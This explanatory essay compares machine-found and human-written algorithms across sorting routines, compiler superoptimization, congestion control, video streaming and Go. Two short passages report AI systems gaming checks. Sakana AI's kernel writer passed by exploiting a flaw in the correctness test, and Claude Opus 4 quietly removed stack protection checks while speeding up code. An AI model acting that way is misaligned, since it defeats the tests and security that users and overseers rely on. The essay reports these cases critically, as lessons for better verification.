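The largest reductions in length are a poor guide to speed. The human routine for up to five items has a separate section for each length and runs only one, so no single call executes most of the 115 instructions. When the researchers trained AlphaDev to reduce running time instead of length, its routines for up to three, four and five items took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time than the human ones.

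Testing can prove that a sorting routine is correct. If a routine only compares and moves numbers, its behaviour depends on their order, not their values. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. If such a routine sorts every possible order of a given length correctly, it will sort any list of that length. Mankowitz and colleagues published exhaustive tests with their programs, so users can check the routines without understanding how they work.

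In this case, though, people could understand them. The human version is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. To sort A, B and C, it first puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The remaining steps calculate the smallest value as min(A, B, C). But C cannot be smaller than B, so

min(A, B, C) = min(A, B),

and the program needs one instruction fewer. In a routine for eight items, AlphaDev found a similar shortcut. At one point, D is never smaller than both A and C, so min(A, C) can replace min(A, C, D).

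Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compare these shortcuts to AlphaGo's move 37 and write that AlphaDev's step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". Unlike move 37, AlphaDev's step can be fully explained by a single inequality. The researchers understood the step as soon as they analysed it, so requiring an explanation would not have meant losing the saved instruction. Without the search, the step would only have been harder to find.

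The team translated the routines for three, four and five items into C++ and added them to LLVM's standard library, which millions of people use. Sorting became up to 70% faster for sequences of five items and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. For five items, the team used a 43-instruction version instead of the 42-instruction one because it produced more efficient C++.

### How much the search contributed

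The 70% figure compares the new routines with the library's old ones, not with the best human sorting networks. Mankowitz and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement, the saved instruction and the absence of conditional jumps. Programmers already knew about the second. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues showed that sorting networks without jumps could make sorting libraries significantly faster. They had expected no real advantage based on the number of comparisons and swaps alone. The gain came from processors that can carry out several instructions at once and can move a value conditionally without a jump. Some of the library's improvement was therefore available from a design people could understand eight years before AlphaDev.

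An older search method could also find the shorter programs if it had a good starting point. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted STOKE's random search to sorting and gave it at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. It failed to find the shortest programs from scratch, but when it started from a near-optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length routines with less computation. AlphaDev did better on the variable-length routines, where a shorter program was not always faster.

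Cassio Neri, an independent researcher, questioned whether AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items was the shortest or the fastest. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported a brute-force proof that no program with fewer than 17 instructions could sort three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a 14-instruction program with a loop and a 15-instruction program without jumps. The 15-instruction program uses the second step of Massalin's sign function, which subtracts a register's own value and the carry from that register.

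The brute-force proof probably held only under the rules of the assembly game, which limited the available instructions and let a program read each memory location only once. Neri's 14-instruction program breaks the second rule. A computer-checked claim can therefore be correct for the programs it covers and still mislead a reader who doesn't know which programs it leaves out.

Neri also wrote a simple C++ version, which was an ordinary sorting network without AlphaDev's shortcut. Recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Neri timed both versions on 32,768 random cases and subtracted the time needed just to go through the list of cases. For the first run with Clang, the ratio was

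(272,347 − 75,740) / (260,922 − 75,740) = 1.06,

with all times in nanoseconds, so AlphaDev's version took 6% longer. The other runs gave the same ranking.

| Compiler and machine | AlphaDev, ns | Neri, ns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang 15.0, online | 196,607 | 185,182 | 1.06 |
| gcc 12.2, online | 280,033 | 225,474 | 1.24 |
| Clang 15.0.7, AMD Ryzen 7 | 78,928 | 73,791 | 1.07 |
| gcc 13.1.1, AMD Ryzen 7 | 72,068 | 57,512 | 1.25 |
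| Clang 15.0.7, Intel i7 | 36,581 | 30,947 | 1.18 |
| gcc 13.1.1, Intel i7 | 26,856 | 20,884 | 1.29 |

Neri's readable design beat AlphaDev's in all six comparisons, and Neri thought somebody had very likely written the same code before. But Neri tested AlphaDev's original machine-level instructions, which a compiler cannot rearrange to suit the surrounding program. LLVM's library uses a C++ translation, so the timings do not show that Neri's code would beat the version people use.

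The results of later tests also depend on the baseline. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, Gamal Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) added AlphaDev's routines to two textbook sorting methods. Merge sort became at least 1.5 times as fast on random lists, while quicksort gained little. The textbook merge sort kept splitting the list until it reached single items. The researchers did not test a human-written routine for short lists, which would probably have removed much of the same work.

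### Language models as superoptimizers

Solver proofs are most practical for short programs without loops. Wei and colleagues used tests instead, so that they could work on longer programs. They collected 8,072 solutions to programming-contest problems, averaging 130 lines of machine-level code, whereas earlier collections had programs of 15 lines at most. They then trained a language model with seven billion weights to take a C program, along with gcc's best translation of it, and write a faster translation. During training, the model's reward was

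t(P) / t(P′) if the new program passed every test, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the running time, P is gcc's translation and P′ is the model's.

Before this training, the model's code passed all the tests for 61.4% of programs and was on average 1.10 times as fast as gcc's. The trained model, SuperCoder, passed for 95.0% and averaged 1.46 times gcc's speed. Wei and colleagues counted a slower or incorrect program as a speedup of 1, since a user could use gcc's version instead. When they let SuperCoder make eight attempts at each program and kept the fastest correct one, the average rose to 1.93. Without gcc's translation to start from, the model could not produce any code that compiled.

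SuperCoder's results show that a leading compiler leaves programs much slower than they could be. They do not show how much speed a programmer would lose by insisting on understandable code, because no experts tried to speed up the same programs by hand. Neri's reply to AlphaDev shows how much difference expert work by hand can make.

Developers also use language models to write kernels, the functions that run on GPUs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has written kernels, and Wei and colleagues mention other groups that train models specifically for this task. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced very large speedups from a system that wrote kernels automatically. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results depended on a flaw in the test code that let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The company acknowledged the flaw and revised its claims. Layzell's search for an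 oscillator had failed in the same way, rewarding circuits that merely amplified radio waves from nearby computers. A strong search tends to find any weakness in its test, so engineers need to check the winning design with a test that the search could not influence.

### What tests and specifications leave out

SuperCoder's evaluation used about nine tests for each program, which together ran 96.2% of the lines and took 87.3% of the possible branches. This is good coverage by ordinary standards, but running a line once does not show that it works for every input. AlphaDev's tests could cover every possible order of five numbers, but they could not be as thorough on another task, reading numbers stored in a compact format that Google uses. AlphaDev's routine for that task was about three times as fast as the human one, but the researchers checked it on only 80 inputs during training.

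Even a complete set of tests would leave some important properties unchecked. Wei and colleagues examined how Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, had changed the programs it sped up. In about a quarter of the cases that passed every test, it had removed a stack protection check. This check places a known value in memory and stops the program if that value is overwritten, as can happen during an attack. The check has no effect on ordinary inputs, so removing it does not make any test fail. Some of the speedup may have come from removing the check, but Wei and colleagues could not separate the effects of the different changes.

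Another change is easy to explain but may also cause a problem that tests on a newer machine would not reveal. The model replaced a loop that counted the 1s in a binary number with a single processor instruction. The oldest 64-bit PC processors lack this instruction, so a compiler that has to support all of them cannot use it by default.

Checks also commonly omit timing. An attacker may be able to work out a secret key by measuring how long encryption takes. Kuepper and colleagues explain that cryptographic programmers therefore avoid code whose sequence of instructions or memory accesses depends on the data, and that aggressive compiler optimizations can remove this protection. A proof that two programs give the same output would not detect such a change, or show whether flight software could still meet its deadlines.

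Even a proof about outputs has exceptions. LLVM leaves the result of some calculations undefined, including certain additions that overflow. Souper's proofs follow LLVM's rules, so a replacement can behave differently in such a case and still count as equivalent. A program that relied on the old behaviour could then stop working as its programmer expected.

Checking works best for a small piece of code with a clear boundary, because engineers can state everything the rest of the system needs from it. Massalin recommended using a superoptimizer on small sections of a program whose overall logic stays easy to follow. Each illegible section then resembles one of Parnas's modules, which hides its contents from the rest of the program. If engineers can't say what would count as a correct answer, as with many tasks for neural networks, they can't prove that a design is correct.

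### The falling cost of proof

Proof has traditionally required a lot of expert work. Kuepper and colleagues note that proving a whole compiler correct is very labour-intensive, and that it is often more practical to prove a checker correct and run it on each of the compiler's outputs. Solvers have also improved and, according to *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020), can now check alternative programs efficiently enough to replace Massalin's quick tests.

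Language models can further reduce the effort of verification by writing the proof as well as the program. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the proof. For the same reason, nobody has to trust Kuepper and colleagues' random search. Models can also leave the proof to another tool, as in a system cited by Wei and colleagues, where a language model rewrites loops to process several numbers at once and a formal tool verifies the new code. Wei and colleagues also point to recent progress on proving that two GPU kernels are equivalent, which would catch a kernel that passed only because of a faulty test.

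If proofs were easier to produce, engineers could use more code they do not understand. Writing the specification would also become a larger share of the remaining work, because someone must still decide what the program has to do. If that person forgets to require the stack protection check, the computer can produce a valid proof for a program without it.

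## Does the advantage hold outside the conditions of the search?

A computer-checked proof covers every input in its specification. But nobody can list every network a video call might cross, so a search or training run for such a task samples only some conditions. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, worked perfectly only over the roughly 10°C range its chip had gone through during the search.

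Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is when a design fails outside its training conditions. Some blame the training conditions and expect a design to work on more kinds of network if it is trained on more kinds. Others answer that engineers who can't explain a design can't predict where it will fail next, so they don't know which conditions to add. The best evidence comes from internet congestion control, where researchers have compared machine-made and hand-written rules for more than a decade.

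### How senders share a link

When several computers send data over one link, each has to set its sending rate without information about the link's capacity or how many others are using it. Packets that arrive faster than the link can carry them wait in a queue, which adds delay, and once the queue is full, the router drops further arrivals. A sender can only infer these conditions from the acknowledgements that come back.

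CUBIC, the default rule in Linux, limits the number of packets in transit, which engineers call the window. It treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. If the window was W at the time of the loss, CUBIC cuts it to 70% of W, and after t seconds sets it to

W + 0.4(t − K)³,

where K is the time the window takes to return to W. If W is 100 packets, K is about 4.2 seconds. The window climbs from 70 to 96 in the first half of that time and creeps up to 100 in the second. It then grows faster and faster, in case the link has spare capacity.

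An engineer can predict from this rule where CUBIC will do badly. On a wireless link that loses packets at random, it will slow down even when there is no congestion. Where the queue can hold a lot of packets, CUBIC will fill it before any packet is lost, and every packet will have to wait.

BBR, a hand-written rule from Google, estimates the link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time, and is designed to keep an amount of data in transit about equal to their product. For a link of 30 megabits per second (Mbps) with a shortest round trip of 30 milliseconds, that is 112,500 bytes, or 75 full-size packets.

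### Remy's rule tables

In 2013 Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina*, described a program called Remy that generates congestion-control rules. The designer gives it a range of networks and an objective. For its general-purpose rules, the range was up to 16 senders, links of 10 to 20 Mbps and round trips of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The objective was the sum, over all senders, of

log(throughput) − δ × log(delay).

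Because of the logarithm, halving one sender's throughput is worthwhile only if another's more than doubles. The constant δ sets how much delay matters. At δ = 1, doubling throughput exactly makes up for doubling delay.

A sender that uses one of Remy's rules tracks the average gap between acknowledgements, the average gap between the sending times of the acknowledged packets, and the ratio of the latest round-trip time to the shortest so far. A table divides the possible combinations of these values into boxes. Each box has an action that multiplies the window by one number, adds another, and sets a minimum time between packets.

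Remy builds the table as follows:

1. It starts with a single box and a default action.
2. It draws at least 16 random networks from the range, simulates each for 100 seconds with every sender using the same table, and finds the box that the senders use most.
3. It tries about 100 changes to that box's action on the same networks, keeps the best, and repeats this until no change helps. It then moves on to the next box.
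4. After several rounds, it splits the most-used box into eight smaller ones and continues.

This took three to five days of processor time for each table, and the finished tables had between 162 and 204 boxes.

The table below compares one of Remy's rules with four earlier methods in simulation. The 15 Mbps link had eight senders and lay within the design range. The mobile link had four senders and replayed speeds that Winstein and Balakrishnan had recorded on Verizon's network. Its speed varied from 0 to 50 Mbps and its round-trip time was 50 milliseconds, so it lay outside the design range.

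| Remy compared with | Throughput, 15 Mbps link | Queueing delay, 15 Mbps link | Throughput, mobile link | Queueing delay, mobile link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 1.7 times | 3.4 times lower | 1.2 times | 1.7 times lower |
| Compound | 2.1 times | 2.7 times lower | 1.3 times | 1.3 times lower |
| Vegas | 3.1 times | 1.2 times lower | 2.2 times | 2.3 times higher |
| XCP, which needs help from routers | 1.4 times | 4.3 times lower | 1.7 times | 1.3 times higher |

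Remy's lead over CUBIC shrank outside the range but did not disappear. In a more direct test, Winstein and Balakrishnan generated one rule for links of exactly 15 Mbps and another for links from 4.7 to 47 Mbps. The narrow rule performed best of all at 15 Mbps, but its performance fell quickly at lower and higher speeds. The broader rule beat CUBIC over almost its whole range, even when routers helped CUBIC manage the queue, but its performance deteriorated outside that range.

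A single box in one of these tables is easy to read. But Winstein and Balakrishnan wrote of the rules that "we do not yet understand clearly why they work", and that working out the purpose of each box would take difficult reverse engineering. They tried to write better rules by hand and failed. They knew of no way to predict how the rules would handle unexpected conditions except exhaustive testing.

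In *TCP ex Machina*, a thread named after the paper on a mailing list for network researchers, a sceptic doubted that Remy could work in arbitrary conditions. Winstein (2013) agreed that this was unproven but replied that no existing method did so either, and listed conditions in which the human designs fail. Crowcroft (2013), a network researcher at Cambridge, thought it would be hard to find a network on which Remy did significantly worse than human designs. Crowcroft acknowledged that someone could build one on purpose, but did not expect a working network designer to do so.

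### How wide the range can be

Sivaraman, Winstein, Balakrishnan and colleagues soon studied the training range more systematically. Their paper, *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, used Remy to generate rules from different assumptions, then tested them on networks that broke those assumptions.

The range of link speeds was easy to widen. A rule designed for speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps matched or beat CUBIC over the entire range. Between 22 and 44 Mbps, its throughput was within 3% of that of a rule designed only for those speeds, but its queueing delay was 46% higher.

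Generalizing across round-trip times was easier still. A rule trained only at 150 milliseconds worked well from 50 to 250 milliseconds but very badly below 50. When Sivaraman and colleagues trained a rule on times from 145 to 155 milliseconds instead, it worked well from 1 to 300 milliseconds.

The rules coped much less well with changes in the number of senders. When 100 senders used a rule trained for one or two, it caused either long queues or so many lost packets that most transmissions were repeats. A rule trained for up to 100 senders avoided this but had lower throughput when only a few were active.

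A rule trained only alongside copies of itself also lost most of the link's capacity when competing with a conventional sender running older software. Including such senders in training solved the problem, raising throughput by 36% and cutting queueing delay by 37% in mixed traffic. But the same training more than doubled queueing delay when no conventional senders were present.

These results support wider training, since it worked in every case and often reduced performance only slightly. They also support the opposing argument, because nobody could have told from the tables that a change of 5 milliseconds would be enough for one variable while another needed a hundred-fold range. Sivaraman and colleagues had to find this out through experiments, all of them simulated, and could test only the variables they had thought of.

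### Aurora

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, replaced the table with a small neural network called Aurora. At regular intervals, the network raises or lowers the sending rate by a percentage. Its inputs are the trend in delay, the ratio of current delay to the lowest so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its reward during training was

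10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator with one sender on links of about 1.2 to 6 Mbps. It used nearly all of the capacity on emulated links of up to 128 Mbps, more than 20 times the fastest in training. It also tolerated more random loss than in training. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), Aurora used 93% of the capacity of a link whose speed kept changing, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC.

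Some of this robustness came from a human design choice. Jay and colleagues used ratios as inputs because, unlike delays in milliseconds, ratios mean much the same on fast and slow links.

Aurora did poorly when the link's delay was only 1 millisecond. Handling real packets added about a millisecond of random variation, which the simulator had left out. The failure was easy to explain afterwards, but this variation had not been on the list of conditions to vary.

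More seriously, the search left out other senders. Jay and colleagues warned that Aurora might treat them unfairly, and that a version trained alongside conventional senders might learn to cause packet loss to make them slow down. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports training Aurora with two senders in a simulated data centre, where their rates never settled. The 93% therefore applies to a sender that has the link to itself. In May 2026, *Fair-Aurora* was still comparing ways to make several Aurora senders share a link.

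### Orca, a learned layer over CUBIC

One response is to keep a familiar rule and let a neural network adjust it. In Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao introduced in 2020, CUBIC changes the window after every acknowledgement as usual, and a neural network occasionally multiplies that window by a factor between one quarter and four. Orca's designers expected it to share a link fairly because it uses CUBIC.

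*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) tested Orca and other learned methods against CUBIC and BBRv3 on emulated networks, using more than 6,000 data flows over 404 hours. When two identical Orca senders shared a link whose queue could hold as much data as the link itself, one got more than twice the throughput of the other. With a queue a fifth of that size, one Orca sender got almost 100 times the throughput of the average competing CUBIC sender. With a very long queue and CUBIC already running, Orca got almost no throughput.

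Orca's CUBIC layer evidently does not guarantee that Orca behaves like CUBIC, because the neural network on top can override it. An engineer who understands the CUBIC layer could easily be misled about how Orca as a whole behaves.

Astraea, another learned method, includes fairness in its training reward. Mazilu and colleagues found that it shared a link very well when round-trip times were within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds. With four senders and a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds, the first sender to start kept much more than its fair share. Astraea still used most of the link's capacity, so a test that measured only total throughput would have missed the failure.

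In the hardest test, Mazilu and colleagues changed the link's capacity and round-trip time at random every ten seconds. CUBIC did best, and BBR was close behind. Astraea achieved less than half of the possible throughput, and a fourth learned method, Sage, did worst. Orca and Astraea use the ratio between the current delay and the lowest recorded so far, so when the route became longer, they responded as if the link were congested. The same kind of ratio had helped Aurora on links far outside its training range.

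This failure does not fully support either side. An engineer could have predicted it from the list of inputs without understanding the neural network, and training on changing routes might reduce it. But none of the three teams had trained on such changes, although they are typical of satellite networks.

The human rules failed in a different test, which combined changing capacity with random packet loss of up to 5%. CUBIC slowed down at every loss, as its formula implies. BBR's rate collapsed because its designers had set it to hold back when loss exceeds 2%. The learned methods resisted random loss. A hand-written rule can therefore be just as brittle as a learned one, but engineers can find and change the number that caused the failure.

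### Pantheon's tests on real networks

Emulated links may leave out whatever causes the next failure. In *Pantheon*, Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018) set up computers on mobile and wired networks in about a dozen places, from Stanford to Nepal. They repeatedly ran the same set of congestion-control methods between these computers for more than a year.

No method did well everywhere. The ranking changed between paths, between the two directions of the same path, and from day to day. PCC, which keeps trying slightly different rates and moves towards whichever scores better, came within 80% of the best throughput from Brazil to a mobile device in Colombia, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. On a mobile connection in California, it had the lowest delay and about half the best throughput. Sprout, which people designed for American mobile networks, worked well on those and poorly elsewhere.

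This weakens any claim based on a few links, whether a human or a machine designed the winner. It also shows that an engineer can understand a rule without knowing how it will perform on a path that nobody has measured. Many of the methods behaved differently from how their creators had described them.

Yan and colleagues then used the measurements to make training more realistic. For each real path, a program adjusted five settings of an emulator, such as its capacity and queue length, until the methods performed much as they had on the real path, with an average error of about 17%. They trained a neural network called Indigo on these emulators and 24 others. On two real wired paths, no other method beat Indigo on both throughput and delay. A version trained without the calibrated emulators did worse.

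### The Puffer trial

Most of these comparisons used artificial traffic. Puffer, a free website from Stanford that streams live American television, tests methods on real viewers.

A streaming service cuts video into pieces a few seconds long, stores each at several levels of quality, and chooses a level before sending each piece. If the piece is too large, the viewer runs out of video and the picture freezes. BBA, the simplest method in the trial, bases its choice only on how many seconds of video the viewer has in reserve, with higher quality when the reserve is large.

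*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned viewers to one of five methods without telling them which. The main trial covered 458,801 streams over about seven months.

| Method | How it chooses | Time frozen | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on the reserve | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| MPC | Plans ahead using an average of recent speeds | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
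| Robust MPC | A more cautious version of MPC | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| Fugu | Plans like MPC, with a neural network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |

MPC and Pensieve had beaten BBA in earlier emulator tests, but with real viewers neither beat it on both measures. Pensieve had some handicaps, since its released code was designed for a high data rate rather than picture quality and could not account for the size of individual pieces.

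Only Fugu beat the simple rule on both. It plans the next five pieces so as to maximise the sum of

quality − |change in quality| − 100 × (seconds frozen).

People wrote this formula and the planner that uses it. The neural network only estimates the probability of each possible delivery time for each piece, and these probabilities determine the expected freezing.

When Yan and colleagues trained the same design's network in an emulator and then gave it to real viewers, it failed badly, doing worse than every other method. Only the training data differed, so this is unusually clear evidence that the realism of the training conditions can determine whether a learned component is the best or the worst choice.

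Fugu needed the neural network as well as real data. A simple weighted sum, which people could have read, led to two to five times as much freezing when trained in the same way. The gain over BBA was real but small in absolute terms. At these rates, an hour of viewing includes about 4 seconds of freezing with Fugu and 7 with BBA.

Small effects like this are hard to measure because only about 3% of streams froze at all. Yan and colleagues calculated that even with a year of viewing per method, they could not reliably detect a 20% difference in freezing. Several earlier claims of improvement were for smaller differences and relied on hours or days of testing. The same uncertainty limits what they could learn about ageing. A version of Fugu trained in February did about as well in August as one retrained every day, but each version had only around four months of viewing time.

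The strongest case for wider training came later, also from Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, found that slow connections made up less than a fifth of Puffer's recorded data, and that very few of those recordings included any freezing. A random training sample would therefore contain very few examples of the conditions a network most needed to handle. Their program groups the recordings by features such as speed and ensures that training includes enough from each group.

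They used it to train Gelato, a neural network that chooses the quality level itself, as Pensieve does. In more than a year on Puffer, Gelato reduced freezing by 78% compared with Fugu, and it was the first method there to improve both quality and freezing by a statistically significant amount. Training on better-balanced data produced a design that worked better than Fugu but was harder to understand, because it has no hand-written planner. But the training recordings and the test both came from Puffer's viewers, so the result does not show how well Gelato would work on another service.

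### Learned parts in production

Most congestion control on the public internet still uses hand-written rules. CUBIC remains the usual default, and Google uses BBR for much of its own traffic. In October 2025 Mazilu and colleagues wrote that learned congestion control was in its early days and needed substantial research before it would be ready for real networks. It is easier to use in data centres, where one company controls every sender. Nvidia researchers have turned a learned policy for data centres into decision trees that can run on a network card.

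Companies have been more willing to use machine learning for narrower decisions. YouTube's servers keep popular pieces of video in fast memory and must constantly choose what to delete. In HALP, a system that Google engineers described in 2023, a hand-written rule selects a few candidates for deletion and a small neural network chooses between them. The system had been in use since early 2022. At peak times, it reduced the amount of requested data missing from fast memory by an average of 9.1%, while using 1.8% more processor time. If the network chooses badly, the server has to fetch a piece of video again, and the network can delete only candidates that the rule selected.

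Video-call software estimates the available network capacity many times a minute. In 2024 Meta's engineers described models that recognise the type of network a caller is using, such as one with random packet loss, and adjust a hand-written estimator's settings to suit it. The hand-written code still calculates the estimate, so an engineer can check how each setting affects it.

Gains have sometimes been small in larger trials. Yan and colleagues report that Facebook tested a method similar to Pensieve on 30 million video streams. The method raised the data rate by 1.6%, with no detectable change in freezing.

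Jay and colleagues proposed a more explicit safeguard for Aurora that would detect when a network differed greatly from those in training and return control to a conventional rule. But when a route suddenly becomes longer, the inputs to a method like Astraea look like ordinary congestion, so a detector that monitors only those inputs may miss the change. Switching back when throughput drops may be more reliable, but a sender can't observe how much bandwidth it has taken from others.

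Mazilu and colleagues describe two newer designs that stay closer to known rules. ORC runs alongside BBR, which keeps ORC from trying decisions that could do worse than BBR alone. Mutant only chooses which of several existing methods to use at a given moment, so an engineer can explain how the sender behaves under each method, though perhaps not why Mutant switched. These safeguards need someone to maintain an understandable rule that is good enough to take over.

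### Weak players that beat KataGo

Crowcroft's defence of Remy assumed that nobody would design a network to defeat it. In Go, however, an opponent is trying to defeat the program. KataGo is a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Human amateurs could still beat their program.

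The attack leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three versions. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

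This is the strongest evidence that wider training may not be enough, because KataGo had played tens of millions of games, the rules of Go never change, and the researchers knew what kind of position to add. But a program people understood would not necessarily be safer. Ordinary good play defeats every hand-written Go program, while KataGo still beats everyone who does not know the trick.

Networks fall somewhere between Go and Crowcroft's picture. Routers do not try to defeat a sender, but a competing sender could gain capacity by finding a pattern that makes other senders slow down. Such a pattern would be easier to find if most of the internet used the same learned rule.

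### What would settle the dispute

A test could distinguish between the two sides' predictions. Researchers would tune a learned controller and a hand-written one on the same range of networks, then freeze both. Engineers would record where they expected each to fail. An independent group would then choose new conditions, including changing routes, competing senders and links faster than any in training. If the engineers predicted the hand-written controller's failures much better than the learned one's, understanding would have a value that average performance does not measure. If they did equally badly on both, this argument for legible rules would be much weaker.

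A second test would copy the method used on KataGo. Researchers would have a program search for realistic networks on which a controller does much worse than CUBIC, add those networks to the controller's training, and repeat the search. Wider training would be working if each search took longer to find a failure and the failures became milder. Researchers should also run the same search on CUBIC and BBR, which may have weaknesses beyond the known ones.

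Formal methods could cover conditions that tests do not sample. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes training more than 100 copies of Aurora under the same conditions. Copies that have learned something general should agree on unfamiliar inputs, so a verification program searches for inputs on which they disagree, and the researchers discard the copies that disagree most. This can help researchers choose a safer controller without understanding how it works. However, copies that make the same mistake will agree, and someone still has to specify which unfamiliar inputs the program should examine.

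## How much is lost when a machine design is made legible?

Discarding the copies of Aurora that disagree most may give engineers a safer controller, but they still won't be able to explain it. Other researchers have rewritten learned controllers as rules that people can read, and measured the loss in performance.

Such a loss is better evidence about the price of legibility than a contest between a machine's design and a human one. Let m be the performance of the machine's design and r that of a readable version of it. If B is the best performance of any possible design and L the best of any legible one, then L is at least r, so

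B − L ≤ (B − m) + (m − r).

The term B − m is the performance still to be gained from designs that nobody has found yet, and m − r is the performance lost by rewriting the machine's design to be readable. A human design gives a similar bound, with its own performance in place of r, but that bound is usually looser because the human design doesn't start from what the machine's search found. The readable version's bound holds only if people can read that version, which researchers have tested much less carefully than performance.

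### Decision trees from neural networks

In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019), Meng, Wang and colleagues describe Metis, a program that turns a trained network into a decision tree. Metis uses distillation, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one. Each branching point compares an input with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, gives an action. The researchers applied Metis to Pensieve, the video-quality controller, and to AuTO, which schedules data transfers inside a data centre.

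1. Metis runs the network and records each situation along with the network's choice. A tree fitted to these records makes some different choices and drifts into situations the network never reached. Metis then lets the network take over, records what it does there, and fits the tree again.
2. It resamples the records so that the tree learns most from the situations where a bad choice would do most harm.
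3. It prunes branches that add little accuracy.

In the second step, the probability of drawing a record of situation s is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected total reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the network takes action a first. The minimum is over all possible actions. Metis therefore often samples situations in which a viewer has almost no video in reserve. Resampling improved the results on 73% of the recorded connections.

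Pensieve's decision tree had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning and 200 afterwards. On a score that combines picture quality, freezing and abrupt changes in quality, it did less than 0.6% worse than the network. For AuTO, which uses one network for long transfers and another for short ones, trees with 2,000 leaves each lost less than 2%. The networks had originally beaten human designs by 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO. Pensieve's tree kept about 95% of that lead, and in both systems, converting the networks to trees lost far less performance than going back to human designs would have.

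A tree can perform better in use than the network it imitates. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds to make each decision, and many short transfers had finished by then. The tree was about 27 times as fast, so Meng and colleagues could use it to schedule medium-sized transfers individually as well. Average completion times improved by 1.5% on one workload and 4.4% on another.

It is less clear that anyone can read these trees. A balanced tree with 200 leaves reaches a decision in about eight comparisons, and one with 2,000 leaves in about eleven. An engineer can easily follow a single decision but would have to keep hundreds of rules in mind to describe the whole controller. Meng and colleagues printed and interpreted only the top four layers of Pensieve's tree.

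Those four layers were still useful because they showed that Pensieve, unlike earlier methods, relies heavily on the quality level of the previous piece of video. When the researchers rebuilt the network to give that input a more direct influence, its score rose by 5.1%.

The tree also made a fault easier to repair. On a steady link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always the 2,850 level, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and alternated between 1,850 and 4,300. The researchers found the fault by counting Pensieve's choices, not by reading the tree. They corrected it by adding more examples of the neglected levels and fitting a new tree, which takes less than a minute, whereas retraining the network takes hours. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the network.

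Much smaller trees might do almost as well. Pensieve's tree agreed with the network on only 84.3% of decisions yet performed almost as well, so many of the choices evidently matter little. Agreement varied by no more than about 10% as the number of leaves rose from a few dozen or fewer to 5,000. Meng and colleagues do not give the video quality for the smallest trees. That would be the most useful figure, because an engineer could memorize a tree with 20 leaves.

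### Formulas for congestion control

Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, produced something closer to a rule an engineer might write. They trained a network in the same way as Aurora, recorded its decisions, and ran an evolutionary search for formulas that reproduced them. The formulas could combine Aurora's three inputs using arithmetic, logical comparisons and a function that measures whether a series of values is rising. They could also set a flag to record that the sender was recovering from congestion.

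The researchers can explain the main conditions in the resulting tree. The sender speeds up when delay is steady and speeds up less when delay starts to rise. Once delay is clearly growing, the sender slows down and sets the flag, and it clears the flag only after delay has levelled off and fallen.

The researchers also made a version with four trees. They grouped network conditions by how well the original neural network had done in them, trained a new neural network for each group, and distilled each one into its own tree. A simple classifier chooses between the trees according to current conditions. The four trees have much the same structure and differ mainly in their thresholds and in how strongly they react.

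The table shows the mean squared difference between each method's throughput and the ideal, in megabits per second, so lower is better. One link lost packets at random, and the other switched between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds.

| Method | Error with random loss | Error with changing capacity | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 823.0 | 126.1 | under 10 microseconds |
| BBR | 93.0 | 123.8 | under 10 microseconds |
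| Aurora | 26.3 | 53.2 | 864 microseconds |
| Single tree | 7.3 | 85.0 | 23 microseconds |
| Four trees | 4.1 | 43.8 | 37 microseconds |

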